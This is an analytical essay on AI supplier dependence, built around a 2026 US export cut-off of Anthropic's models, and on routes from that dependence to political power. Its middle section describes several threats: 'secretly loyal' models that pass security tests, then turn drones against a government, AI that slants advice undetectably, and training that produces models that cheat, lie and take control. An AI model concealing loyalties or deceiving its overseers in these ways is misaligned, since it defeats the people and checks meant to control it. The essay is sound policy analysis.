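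### How access came back

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that about 100 American organisations got the model back. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable available worldwide again the next day. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to them.

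Under the government's conditions, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with officials on how it handles current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic has to watch for malicious activity in order to report it, and it already kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. This arrangement is a limited form of Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and it resulted from a dispute over a chokepoint.

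Anthropic had also added a filter to Fable that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but stopped harmless coding requests more often than before. Subscribers could use Fable within their normal plans only until 7 July, and then had to pay for it separately.

### What users lost

Legion, an American company that builds software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion said it had instantly lost the model at the centre of its development work, and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Companies that ask a court to block a government order have to argue that the harm is irreparable, so this wording is weak evidence of how much Legion lost. Legion had also had access to the model for only three days, which is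 a very short time to become dependent on it.

But software can create dependence faster than people do. Some companies had set their systems to adopt Anthropic's newest model automatically. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that requests to Fable might be buried in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses' work stopped mid-task. The British MP Al Carns said UK hospitals had been piloting the model. Patients probably noticed little, because a pilot is not yet part of ordinary care.

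Other customers were barely affected. Cosmic, whose software runs AI agents for websites, moved its customers' agents from Fable to Opus 4.8. When Fable returned, Cosmic left the agents on Opus 4.8 unless customers asked to switch back, and its *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* still recommended Opus 4.8 for most work. If Cosmic's experience was typical, b in the formula was close to v, and most users lost little.

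The imaginary firm with no fallback would have lost $19 million in June and regained access a day before it finished switching. But nobody knew on 12 June how long the cut-off would last, so the firm would have had to start switching anyway. Customers were unlikely to recover such losses from Anthropic because, as Mishcon de Reya notes, most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend the service to comply with the law.

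### How governments reacted

Outside the United States, many politicians took the order as proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for AI. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The European Commission said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*. It also urged adoption of its existing proposals to reduce Europe's reliance on foreign technology.

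The law professor Théodore Christakis thinks people were wrong to see the cutoff as aimed at Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he points out that officials first asked for the models to be taken down for everyone, including Americans. American law gave them no quick way to order this, so they used export controls, which apply only to foreigners. His explanation fits the sequence of events better than a plan to exclude allies does. But it gives dependent countries little reassurance, because it means a domestic dispute in the United States can accidentally cut off foreign hospitals and banks.

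The order also surprised lawyers. The Commerce Department had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it, and companies had relied on those opinions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether the order was lawful, because a user who sends a question and gets an answer never receives the model itself. A court might eventually agree, but too late to help a firm that had lost access for 19 days.

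Members of Congress from both parties criticised the process. Kessler confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter without the interdepartmental review it uses for licences. He also said developers now knew the government had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Customers therefore have to treat another cut-off as possible.

### Quieter ways to lose access

A developer can limit who gets a new model from the start, rather than cutting off existing users. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to a few companies and organisations through Project Glasswing, its cyberdefence programme. By early June about 150 organisations had access. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the process was not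 ideal.

Selective release helps defenders by giving software makers time to fix flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. But everyone else then relies on the chosen organisations to fix those flaws, and on the developer and its government to choose them well. A bank outside the programme has no access to lose, but it may still face attackers or competitors with an equally capable model.

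Some restrictions depend on where users are. Anthropic, for example, doesn't allow access to its products from China. Governments can force such restrictions on ordinary software too. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 because of an American executive order. Adobe later obtained a licence to resume them.

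Price and policy changes can have the same effect on a customer as a partial cut-off. If the supplier of a model worth $1 million a day raises its fee by $150,000 a day, the firm in the example will pay, because its fallback would cost it $200,000 a day. If the increase were $250,000 a day, the firm would do better to use the fallback until it had switched. A stricter filter or a new rule on data storage works similarly, but its effect depends on the user. The filter Anthropic added to Fable matters little to someone who writes letters, but could be a serious nuisance to someone who debugs software.

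Developers also retire old models, often because they want the chips for newer ones. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users after complaints. Anthropic's customers relied on older models to keep working in June 2026, so a supplier that retires old models quickly leaves its customers with a worse fallback.

A supplier can also change a model without the customer noticing. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls the result "silent degradation". In his example, a bank's loan-approval system keeps returning decisions on time, but the decisions gradually get worse, either because the supplier has updated the model or because the bank's applicants have changed. The bank's monitoring doesn't detect the problem, so nobody switches to the fallback.

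### How deep reliance goes

Financial regulators have thought about shared suppliers for longer than most, because banks already rely on a few cloud companies. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, about three-quarters of British financial firms were using AI and another tenth planned to start within three years. General-purpose models like those OpenAI and Anthropic sell accounted for only about a sixth of the uses. Most of the firms' AI systems could make some decisions, but very few worked without any human involvement.

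In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that relying on a few outside suppliers of models and computing could endanger the whole financial system. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators internationally, reached similar conclusions. This worries regulators more than it worries any single bank because, as in the case of the 100 firms, each bank can see its own contracts but not how many others plan to use the same fallback. Banks that share a model may also make the same mistakes at the same time, and having a backup supplier would not prevent this.

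British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a *critical third party* if its failure could threaten financial stability, which puts the company under regulators' direct supervision. That supervision would help if an AI supplier had a technical failure or went bankrupt, but it would not have helped in June 2026, when the supplier was working normally and a foreign government told it to stop.

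Reliance is broader outside finance but harder to measure. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its digital technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc, according to figures from EU institutions cited in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). These figures cover far more than AI, and most of that technology would be much harder to replace than a model. In India, Anthropic's second-largest market, Tata Consultancy Services is providing Claude to 50,000 of its employees.

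In February 2026 President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In March the armed forces were reportedly still using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran (Fortune, 2026). The six months was a deadline rather than a measurement of how long switching takes, but it suggests that a large organisation with plenty of money and several other suppliers may need far longer than the 20 days in the earlier example.

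The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a reason to think reliance will deepen slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI will be transformative and that models will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. A hospital has to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and settle who is responsible for errors before it can hand important work to a new model. On this view, even a large lead in capability gives the leader little immediate power, because few customers have yet reorganised their work around its models. The British survey and Cosmic's experience both support this.

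Slow change reduces v, the daily value of the model, but it probably also increases d, the time needed to replace it. A firm that gains $100,000 a day but needs 200 days to switch would lose $20 million without a fallback, as much as the firm that gains $1 million a day and switches in 20. The slow-adoption argument is therefore strongest for the next few years, while organisations are still learning to use AI and their staff remember how to work without it. It weakens once they have dismissed or retrained the people who used to do the work. It also applies less to users who adopt quickly, such as programmers, and to cyberdefence, where attackers can strike before defenders have reorganised.

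### Dependence in both directions

AI developers depend on their customers too. Anthropic told a court in March that losing government business was causing it "immediate and irreparable" harm. Legion later said much the same about losing Fable. But Anthropic's revenue grew enormously over the following months, so it could do without even the American government as a customer. A judge also ruled that the Pentagon could not enforce its measures against the company.

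Foreign customers have more influence as a group. If they still provided about a third of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026, as they had in 2025, losing all of them would have cost the company roughly $62 million a day. A developer is therefore unlikely to cut off a whole continent for commercial reasons. Its government has less reason to hold back, because it can order a cut-off without losing the revenue itself. In June, for example, Anthropic would have borne most of the cost of a government decision it opposed.

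Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle respond to a cut-off by withholding what they supply to the chip industry, but this would take effect much more slowly. Anthropic's users lost Fable within hours. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, chip factories would keep using the machines they had, and American data centres would keep running the chips already installed. The embargo would slow the growth of American computing over months and years. It would also hurt ASML and its customers in allied countries.

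Mutual dependence therefore protects the Netherlands or Taiwan much better than it protects a country that only buys AI, and it protects large customers better than small ones. Even a hospital in Amsterdam that lost access to its AI model couldn't use ASML's position to regain it unless the Dutch government decided that the hospital's problem was worth a trade dispute.

A state that uses a chokepoint may weaken it over time. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to rely on it less. Some companies reacted immediately in June by signing backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service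 in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe, Russia and China spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Europe's system, Galileo, did not offer its first services until 2016.

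## How dependence could become political power

A city depends on electricity, but its power company does not govern it. Regulators limit the company's prices, and if its managers cut the supply to force a change in the law, the police could arrest them and engineers could restore it. Claim 6, that economic power becomes political power, needs a reason why such defences would fail against a supplier of AI.

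For a company to go from serving a state to ruling it, four things would have to be true:

1. Rivals cannot close the company's lead, so the state has nobody else to buy from.
2. The company's AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose cooperation rulers need.
3. The AI obeys the company's leaders, even when they break the law.
4. The state does not intervene while it still can.

A head of government who wanted to rule without limits would also need obedient AI that can replace people, but would already have an army and a police force.

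Companies have become rulers before. *Techno-oligarchy*, an opinion column in Daily Sabah, compares today's technology firms to the East India Company, a trading business that came to wage wars, collect taxes and govern territory. The company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765 and conquered much of India with an army of mostly Indian soldiers, many of whom rebelled in 1857. The British government, which had regulated the company since 1773, took over its territories in 1858. So the company's rule depended on people who could refuse to serve it, and the government's takeover left Indians still under foreign rule.

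SpaceX has something like a veto over military operations that rely on its Starlink satellites, though it can't order them. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. But SpaceX doesn't tax or govern anyone, so the columnist goes too far in calling it already far more powerful than the East India Company was.

In *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes how AI could help a company or a politician gain extreme power. Someone could use AI to seize an institution by force or deception. Economic forces could make a few actors rich enough to influence governments or ignore them. People could also lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. Hadshar worries most about combinations of these, and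 says the experts she consulted disagree about which matters most.

### A lead that rivals cannot close

Cotra expects societies to need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. Auditors may need it to detect fraud that is too fast and subtle for people to follow, and police may need it against drones that can hunt down anyone.

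While several companies sell AI of similar quality, a state can use one company's system to check another's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra fears that this protection will disappear once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then amount to far more progress, as the lag formula showed. Human institutions and other companies' AI might be unable to defend against the leader's system, leaving people to rely on that same system (Claude, in Cotra's example) for protection against it.

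She describes two ways the leading company could use this position. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces after training it to put the company's wishes above the chain of command, which would be like having foreign double agents run the government. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten even the American military. A company that did this wouldn't need anyone to depend on it, so this danger could arise even if claims 4 and 5 were false. But the company would still have to pay for its chips without selling its best product.

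Cotra says all this depends on how sharply progress accelerates, and Forethought gives only even odds that software alone would keep it accelerating. Theft might also shorten the lead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, worries that spies would steal the leader's models or methods if it delayed deployment, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026). But the stolen AI would probably go to another powerful state, since the thief would still need a great many chips to run it.

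Having several near-equal rivals is the best protection against a single dominant company, and it helps if new hardware reaches all of them quickly. The leader has to rely on better software to stay ahead if rivals get a new chip within weeks, but if they wait a year or more, it can run more research experiments than they can throughout that time. Cotra points out, however, that companies in a close race have less time to make their AI safe, and that governments would find it hard to keep rivals level on purpose. Rivals can also merge, as in a fictional scenario in the 80,000 Hours profile, where the leading company, Apex, proposes a merger that would give it 60 per cent of the compute behind American AI systems.

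### Replacing the people whom rulers need

Today even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this dependence spreads power through society, and that advanced AI could end the dependence. A leader could replace people with AI systems that are *singularly loyal*, meaning they obey one person or a small group.

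A conventional coup is difficult partly because the plotters have to persuade people to join. Backing a failed coup can be fatal, so each officer wants to know whether the others will take part. The forum post *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* notes that scholars therefore model coups as coordination problems, and that obedient AI agents would remove the problem. Democracies are especially exposed because they rely partly on professional norms and on many separate offices that can block an order. These defences work only if the plotter needs many people to cooperate.

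Cooperation also matters after a leader has started to dismantle a democracy. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* reports that, in such cases since the Cold War, opponents who relied only on courts, legislatures and elections had about a 7.5 per cent chance of stopping the process, compared with around 53 per cent when there was broad civil resistance, such as strikes, boycotts and protests. Some of this difference may arise because people join movements that already look likely to win. Even so, a ruler who could replace strikers with AI would have much less to fear from them.

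Hadshar points out that large projects have needed many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million today. AI could let a few people do work on this scale without convincing anyone else that it was acceptable. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in December 2025, she said that a billionaire who wants more human workers has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do the job, while the owner of a capable AI could run more copies until computing power ran out.

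Compute limits how many copies of an AI system a company can run, as a rough calculation shows. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose an AI system that could do an office worker's whole job needed one H100-equivalent and ran 168 hours a week instead of 40. OpenAI's compute could then do the work of 7.3 million full-time employees, nearly five times Amazon's workforce. If each system needed ten H100-equivalents, the figure would be 730,000, about half of Amazon's workforce. A chip with ten times the price-performance would raise that to 7.3 million for the same money. A company with sole access to the chip would gain this workforce, while its rivals and its government would not.

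These workers could plan, persuade and write software, but they couldn't physically guard a parliament. Replacing soldiers would take armed drones and robots, which factories would have to build and armies would have to accept. Davidson and colleagues expect armies to be cautious, though they think competition between countries could rush them. But a coup might not need a full robot army. According to the 80,000 Hours profile, a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power because they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

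AI could also help someone gain power before it replaced any soldiers. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario in which only a few executives or officials have access to AI that surpasses the best experts at strategy, persuasion, weapons design and hacking. This group could use the AI to strengthen its position step by step until a coup became possible.

All of this requires much better AI than existed when Hadshar gave her interview. She said that if AI never advanced beyond that level, she wouldn't be very concerned about extreme concentration of power, only about the moderate kind that large companies already have.

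Spreading hardware quickly does more to keep rivals level than to stop dependence from becoming political power. If cheap, capable chips reach every employer quickly, no single company has an AI workforce that its rivals can't match, but workers everywhere lose their bargaining power sooner.

### Whether the AI would obey

A company that supplied AI to a government would have to hide any plan to use that AI against the government. Davidson and colleagues call an AI *secretly loyal* if it appears to serve its users and the law while advancing someone else's interests. A chief executive could order the company's current AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which could build it into the one after, without any human employee needing to know. If the resulting models passed the army's security tests and the army used them in its drones, the executive could later turn those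 drones against the government. Hadshar adds that an attacker with a large lead in hacking could disable or take over military AI that others had built.

The plan would fail if the AI didn't reliably obey the plotters. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that present training methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks that if developers built advanced AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of AI systems taking control from humans would be close to a coin flip. A ruler who had replaced all human staff with such systems would have nobody to turn to if the systems stopped following orders.

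Unreliable AI may therefore deter some plotters, as the 80,000 Hours profile suggests, but only those who realise it is unreliable. So progress in making AI do what its operators intend could make those operators more dangerous. An AI that refused to help anyone break the law would be safer in this respect than one that did as it was told.

Users also limit the developer's power, because today they mostly decide what their AI does. This limit weakens if the models favour the developer in ways users can't detect, for example by giving slightly slanted advice about a merger or an election. Downloading an open-weight model doesn't remove a bias it already has.

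Auditors can detect a hidden loyalty in a model more easily if they have AI as good as the model they are examining. They are less likely to have it if hardware spreads slowly, because the company with the best chips may have the only AI capable of checking its models. A government could ask several independent developers to test one another's models if hardware spreads quickly.

### Whether the state would step in

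Governments can tax a company, regulate it, cut off its electricity or arrest its managers. In June 2026 an American order led Anthropic to take its newest models offline within hours, so in that case the state had more power than the company. In November, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress's top priority must be to rein in the leading AI companies, pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything.

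Hadshar's fictional scenario shows how a state might lose this advantage. Apex, an AI company, automates AI research in 2029, and the US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger, the council produces economic models that predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal quietly goes no further. Apex never uses force, and the state still has the legal power to shut it down, but officials depend on Apex for money, security and even their understanding of the problem.

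The scenario is deliberately simplified, and parts of it could go differently. The president might ask a rival's AI for a second opinion, or other council members might unite against Apex. Courts and journalists would also have strong reasons to expose what was happening. But they would have to do it quickly, because if AI made years' worth of progress between two elections, voters could remove a government only after it had lost control of most of the important decisions.

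When hardware spreads slowly, most of the compute stays in a few enormous data centres. This makes it easier for the company's own government to intervene, because officials can find and seize the data centres, but harder for every other government, which cannot reach them. If good chips were everywhere, no government could easily control them, but each could run its own AI and would have less reason to fear a single supplier.

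The most drastic response is nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or direct control of a company. A reader named Linch commented under Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering its government. The executive branch might then control which models developers release and what goals they train those models to pursue. Linch still found this concerning because it could also concentrate power.

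Forethought's *AGI and World Government* tentatively argues that a government should lead the first project to build AI as generally capable as people, because nobody has designed or tested company boards for governing political power. A chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it. Democratic governments at least have courts, elections and centuries of practice at limiting their leaders.

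Amodei, whose company would be among those affected, told CBS in September 2026 that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company. According to the critical commentary *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, he suggested oversight or joint governance by several democratic governments. The commentary objects that a truly democratic process would first let the public decide whether anyone should build such AI.

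Amodei has an obvious interest in keeping control of his company, but his worry is sound. A president who nationalised the leading developer would command both the army and the best AI. In the interview, Hadshar described a head of state who has the government's AI systems trained to obey the leader personally instead of the constitution. The change might seem harmless for years, until the leader cancels an election and the AI systems, which by then make up most of the government's staff, go along with it. The 80,000 Hours profile warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for companies to seize power but easier for officials.

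Nationalisation would do little for people in other countries. A hospital in Brazil that had relied on an American company would now rely on the American government, which has more reasons to use the dependence for political ends.

### Losing influence without a coup

Ordinary people could lose political power even if nobody seized it. Governments have practical reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove these reasons, and call the problem the *intelligence curse*. The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of states funded by oil or minerals to neglect and repress their people, whose work they do not need.

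Suppose a government spends $10 billion on schools and hospitals, which raises wages by $50 billion. With a 30 per cent tax on wages, it gets back $15 billion and makes a profit of $5 billion. If AI takes over four-fifths of the work, the same spending might raise wages by only $10 billion. The government would then get back $3 billion and lose $7 billion, so a ruler interested only in revenue would close the schools and build data centres instead.

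An elected government might keep schools open because voters want them, whether or not they raise revenue. Norway found large oil reserves in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services. It already had strong institutions when the money arrived, which suggests that established democracies could withstand the intelligence curse too. But Norway still needed its people to work, fight and pay taxes, and no country has yet tested whether a democracy can last when its government hardly needs its citizens.

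*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond governments. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they needed human participation. A company that keeps human staff out of loyalty loses business to one that switches to cheaper AI, and a ministry or a newspaper faces similar pressure. Each decision to switch to AI makes sense to the person who makes it, but together these decisions leave people with less and less influence over the institutions they depend on.

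Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies profiting from automation will spend some of their money on influencing politics and public opinion, which will help them automate more. This would make it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics. The researchers don't assume that AI advances suddenly or that anyone plans this outcome, so gradual progress and a competitive market offer little protection against it.

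Workers receive about 55 per cent of national income, according to the forum post on extreme power concentration. If AI does more of the work, some of that income moves to the owners of capital, and it doesn't matter much whether they own model developers, chipmakers or the businesses that use AI. Ownership of capital is far more concentrated than the ability to work. If hardware spread quickly, more companies would share the gains, but income could shift from workers to owners faster.

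This process might not concentrate power in a few people. *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes concentration from a *power shift*, in which many actors still hold power but none of them are human. Efforts to stop a few organisations from gaining control could therefore keep the market competitive and still leave no human in control.

### How likely it is

nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a post written for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thought there was an even chance of both would get about 11.5 per cent, before adding anything for futures in which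 the assumptions fail.

Routes involving a head of government account for most of the 23 per cent. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which company leaders act without a head of government add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's home government would probably notice the threat and could act against it.

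The figures have wide ranges and rest largely on the author's judgement. Some are direct guesses, and the rest come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed guesses. Estimates of this kind are very sensitive to the chance assigned to each step. If a route has four steps and each has a 70 per cent chance, the overall chance is 24 per cent. It falls to 6 per cent if each step has a 50 per cent chance, and rises to 41 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance. The steps also affect one another, since a company with an enormous lead would find it easier to deceive its government.

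Other estimates are very different. *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a more than 50 per cent chance that the present course leads to stable autocracy, using a simulation in which the time to prevent it runs out around 2027. Its author expects parts of the analysis to be wrong. A stable autocracy could also have far more than 25 people in charge, so the two estimates don't measure the same thing.

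Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises putting precise-looking probabilities on catastrophe. Its writers, who have spent their careers studying environmental fears and say they have no special knowledge of AI, recommend examining each path to disaster and the assumptions behind it. They expect new risks to look more like old ones than either side admits. One old risk is an ambitious head of government with a loyal security force, which nonplus ranks above the newer idea of a company that rules the world. That ranking is easier to defend than any of the percentages because governments already command armies and police.

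The ranking could change if a company gained exclusive hardware just as AI began to automate research. Its government might then have months instead of years to notice the lead and respond. If everyone could buy the same hardware, a company would find it harder to overpower its government, but a president who could take over the country's data centres would be in almost as strong a position as before.

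## What could reduce dependence, and what each measure costs

Governments outside the United States and China have responded to dependence mainly by building data centres. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of projects that use substantial public money to strengthen a country's own computing, models or data. The index grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 by mid-2026, across 67 countries and the European Union, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

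National computing addresses claim 3, that few organisations have the hardware. Open models and fallbacks address claim 4, competition law addresses claim 5, and rules about whom an AI obeys address claim 6. All of these measures have drawbacks, and some worsen the problem described in another claim.

### Does a national data centre end dependence?

About three-fifths of the projects build computing infrastructure, but few countries spend much on it. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and outside the top ten a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion, while a computing centre in Cape Town for African universities has about $4.2 million. The investment totals include money that governments have announced but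 not spent.

Most of the hardware is American. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects, and about half of all the projects have a disclosed American partner. CNAS concludes that a national data centre only moves a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another.

The move still helps, because a supplier can withdraw a rented model within hours but can't easily take back chips that are already running. A country that lost access to new chips could keep using its old ones. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the country's share of it would fall to 38 per cent of its starting level after one year and 15 per cent after two. Its government could use that time to settle the dispute or find another supplier, provided it had spare parts and could maintain the software.

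How much protection a country gets also depends on who runs the data centre and which model runs inside it.

| Arrangement | What a foreign order could stop quickly | What the country would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Rented closed model | The model | Any fallback it has ready |
| Local data centre run by a foreign cloud company | The cloud service and any closed model on it | The building, and perhaps the chips |
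| Locally run data centre with a closed foreign model | The model | Working chips |
| Locally run data centre with a downloaded model | Deliveries of new chips | Working chips and a working model |

Abu Dhabi's cloud is in the second row. Its more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs are inside the emirate, so government data stays there, but Oracle operates the service and must obey American law.

### Europe's plan and its price

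On 3 June 2026, nine days before the American directive against Anthropic's models, the European Commission proposed a "technological sovereignty" package of a new chips act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, an open-source strategy and a plan for AI in energy. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Unveils Sweeping Tech Sovereignty Push, Balancing Autonomy with Openness* that American companies hold more than 70 per cent of the EU's cloud market. In a shortage, the chips act would let Brussels override commercial contracts and put urgent orders first. That power would do little for AI, since European factories make almost none of the leading AI chips.

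The cloud act would sort services for public bodies into four levels. Level 1 mainly requires providers to keep data and infrastructure in the EU, which the big American companies can do. The Commission expects about 70 per cent of existing public workloads to stay at this level. At level 2, a foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its service will continue and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans* (2026). It is hard to see how an American company could promise this, since the June order bound Anthropic regardless of its contracts with customers.

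The Commission hopes the act will be adopted in late 2027. In November, the two members of the European Parliament responsible for it proposed a single European standard to prevent what they called "sovereignty washing", according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They also proposed requiring private operators of critical services, such as energy and transport companies, to assess whether they need the higher levels, techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* reports.

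Estimates of the cost of these rules vary widely. The Commission's upper figure is €18 billion. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, put the cost at €115 billion over a decade, according to ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims*. More than two-thirds of that would go on redesigning and rewriting software. A trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta paid for the study. The study's scenarios range from €35.6 billion to €233 billion, depending mostly on how many private companies the rules cover. TechCentral.ie's *The price of our digital sovereignty* points out that the study doesn't estimate the value of security or resilience, so it can't show whether the rules are worth their cost.

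Building European alternatives would cost far more than the rules. Agence Europe's *€320 billion needed over 10 years to strengthen EU’s autonomy* reports that the Commission thinks Europe needs €200 billion for data centres by 2036, mostly from private investors, and €120 billion for semiconductors. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these figures are largely targets for attracting money rather than budgets.

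Nicklas Lundblad, who previously led public policy work at Google DeepMind, estimated in CEPA's *Digital Sovereignty* that matching American cloud and AI companies would cost Europe at least €500 billion (nearly $600 billion) over a decade. He put the price of broader technological independence at €3.6 trillion. Almost half of that is growth he assumes Europe would lose by using worse technology in the meantime. He would rather spend €300 billion on partnerships with many countries.

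His figure of $582 billion for cloud and AI now looks low, although his background might suggest that he exaggerates the cost of doing without American companies. Five American technology companies made $230 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace they spend $582 billion in less than eight months.

One European target for computing capacity looks small, and another looks very ambitious. President Macron wants Europe to have one gigawatt by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, according to *IA : Macron veut doter l’Europe d’un gigawatt de capacité de calcul* (Njeh, 2026). OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants to raise Europe's share of global computing from 5 to 15 per cent by 2030, according to Tech.eu's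 *Europe at "acute risk of marginalisation" unless billions in AI funding committed* (2026). The plan involves €100 billion of European commitments and €1.5 trillion from private investors. If the world's compute grew 2.6-fold a year for four years, Europe's would have to grow about 137-fold to reach that share.

Keeping essential services running through a cut-off would cost much less than matching the leaders. At $2 an hour each, 10,000 H100s cost about $175 million a year and could run the largest open-weight models on more than 150 separate clusters. ECFR's *Get over your X* similarly recommends building "just enough" capability in space, chips, cloud and AI, where it says the risk of foreign pressure is greatest. Keeping essential services running seems the most defensible reason for public computing, though it would not give Europe a frontier developer.

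### Pooling computers

In September, Macron proposed an alternative to American and Chinese AI (also reported in Estado de Minas' *Macron pede um modelo alternativo de IA*, 2026). His proposal would pool computing power with countries outside Europe. Pooling helps most with training, which needs many chips working together. Ten countries with 10,000 chips each could not train a very large model separately, but might manage it together.

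A smaller version began in Paris on 2 December, when seven EU countries launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory whose founding partners include the American chip designer AMD. The countries are considering giving it 100 million GPU-hours a year from public computers, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running day and night. If all were H100s, they would provide less than 1 per cent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The comparison is a little unfair because the laboratory plans to do long-term research instead of competing with chatbots.

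A pool is less useful as a reserve. If an American order cut off all the members on the same day, they would all want the shared machines at once, like the 100 firms in the earlier example. The country hosting the machines could also serve itself first. Members would need to agree in advance on who gets how much, and the non-profit's launch document does not yet specify which sites will supply the hours.

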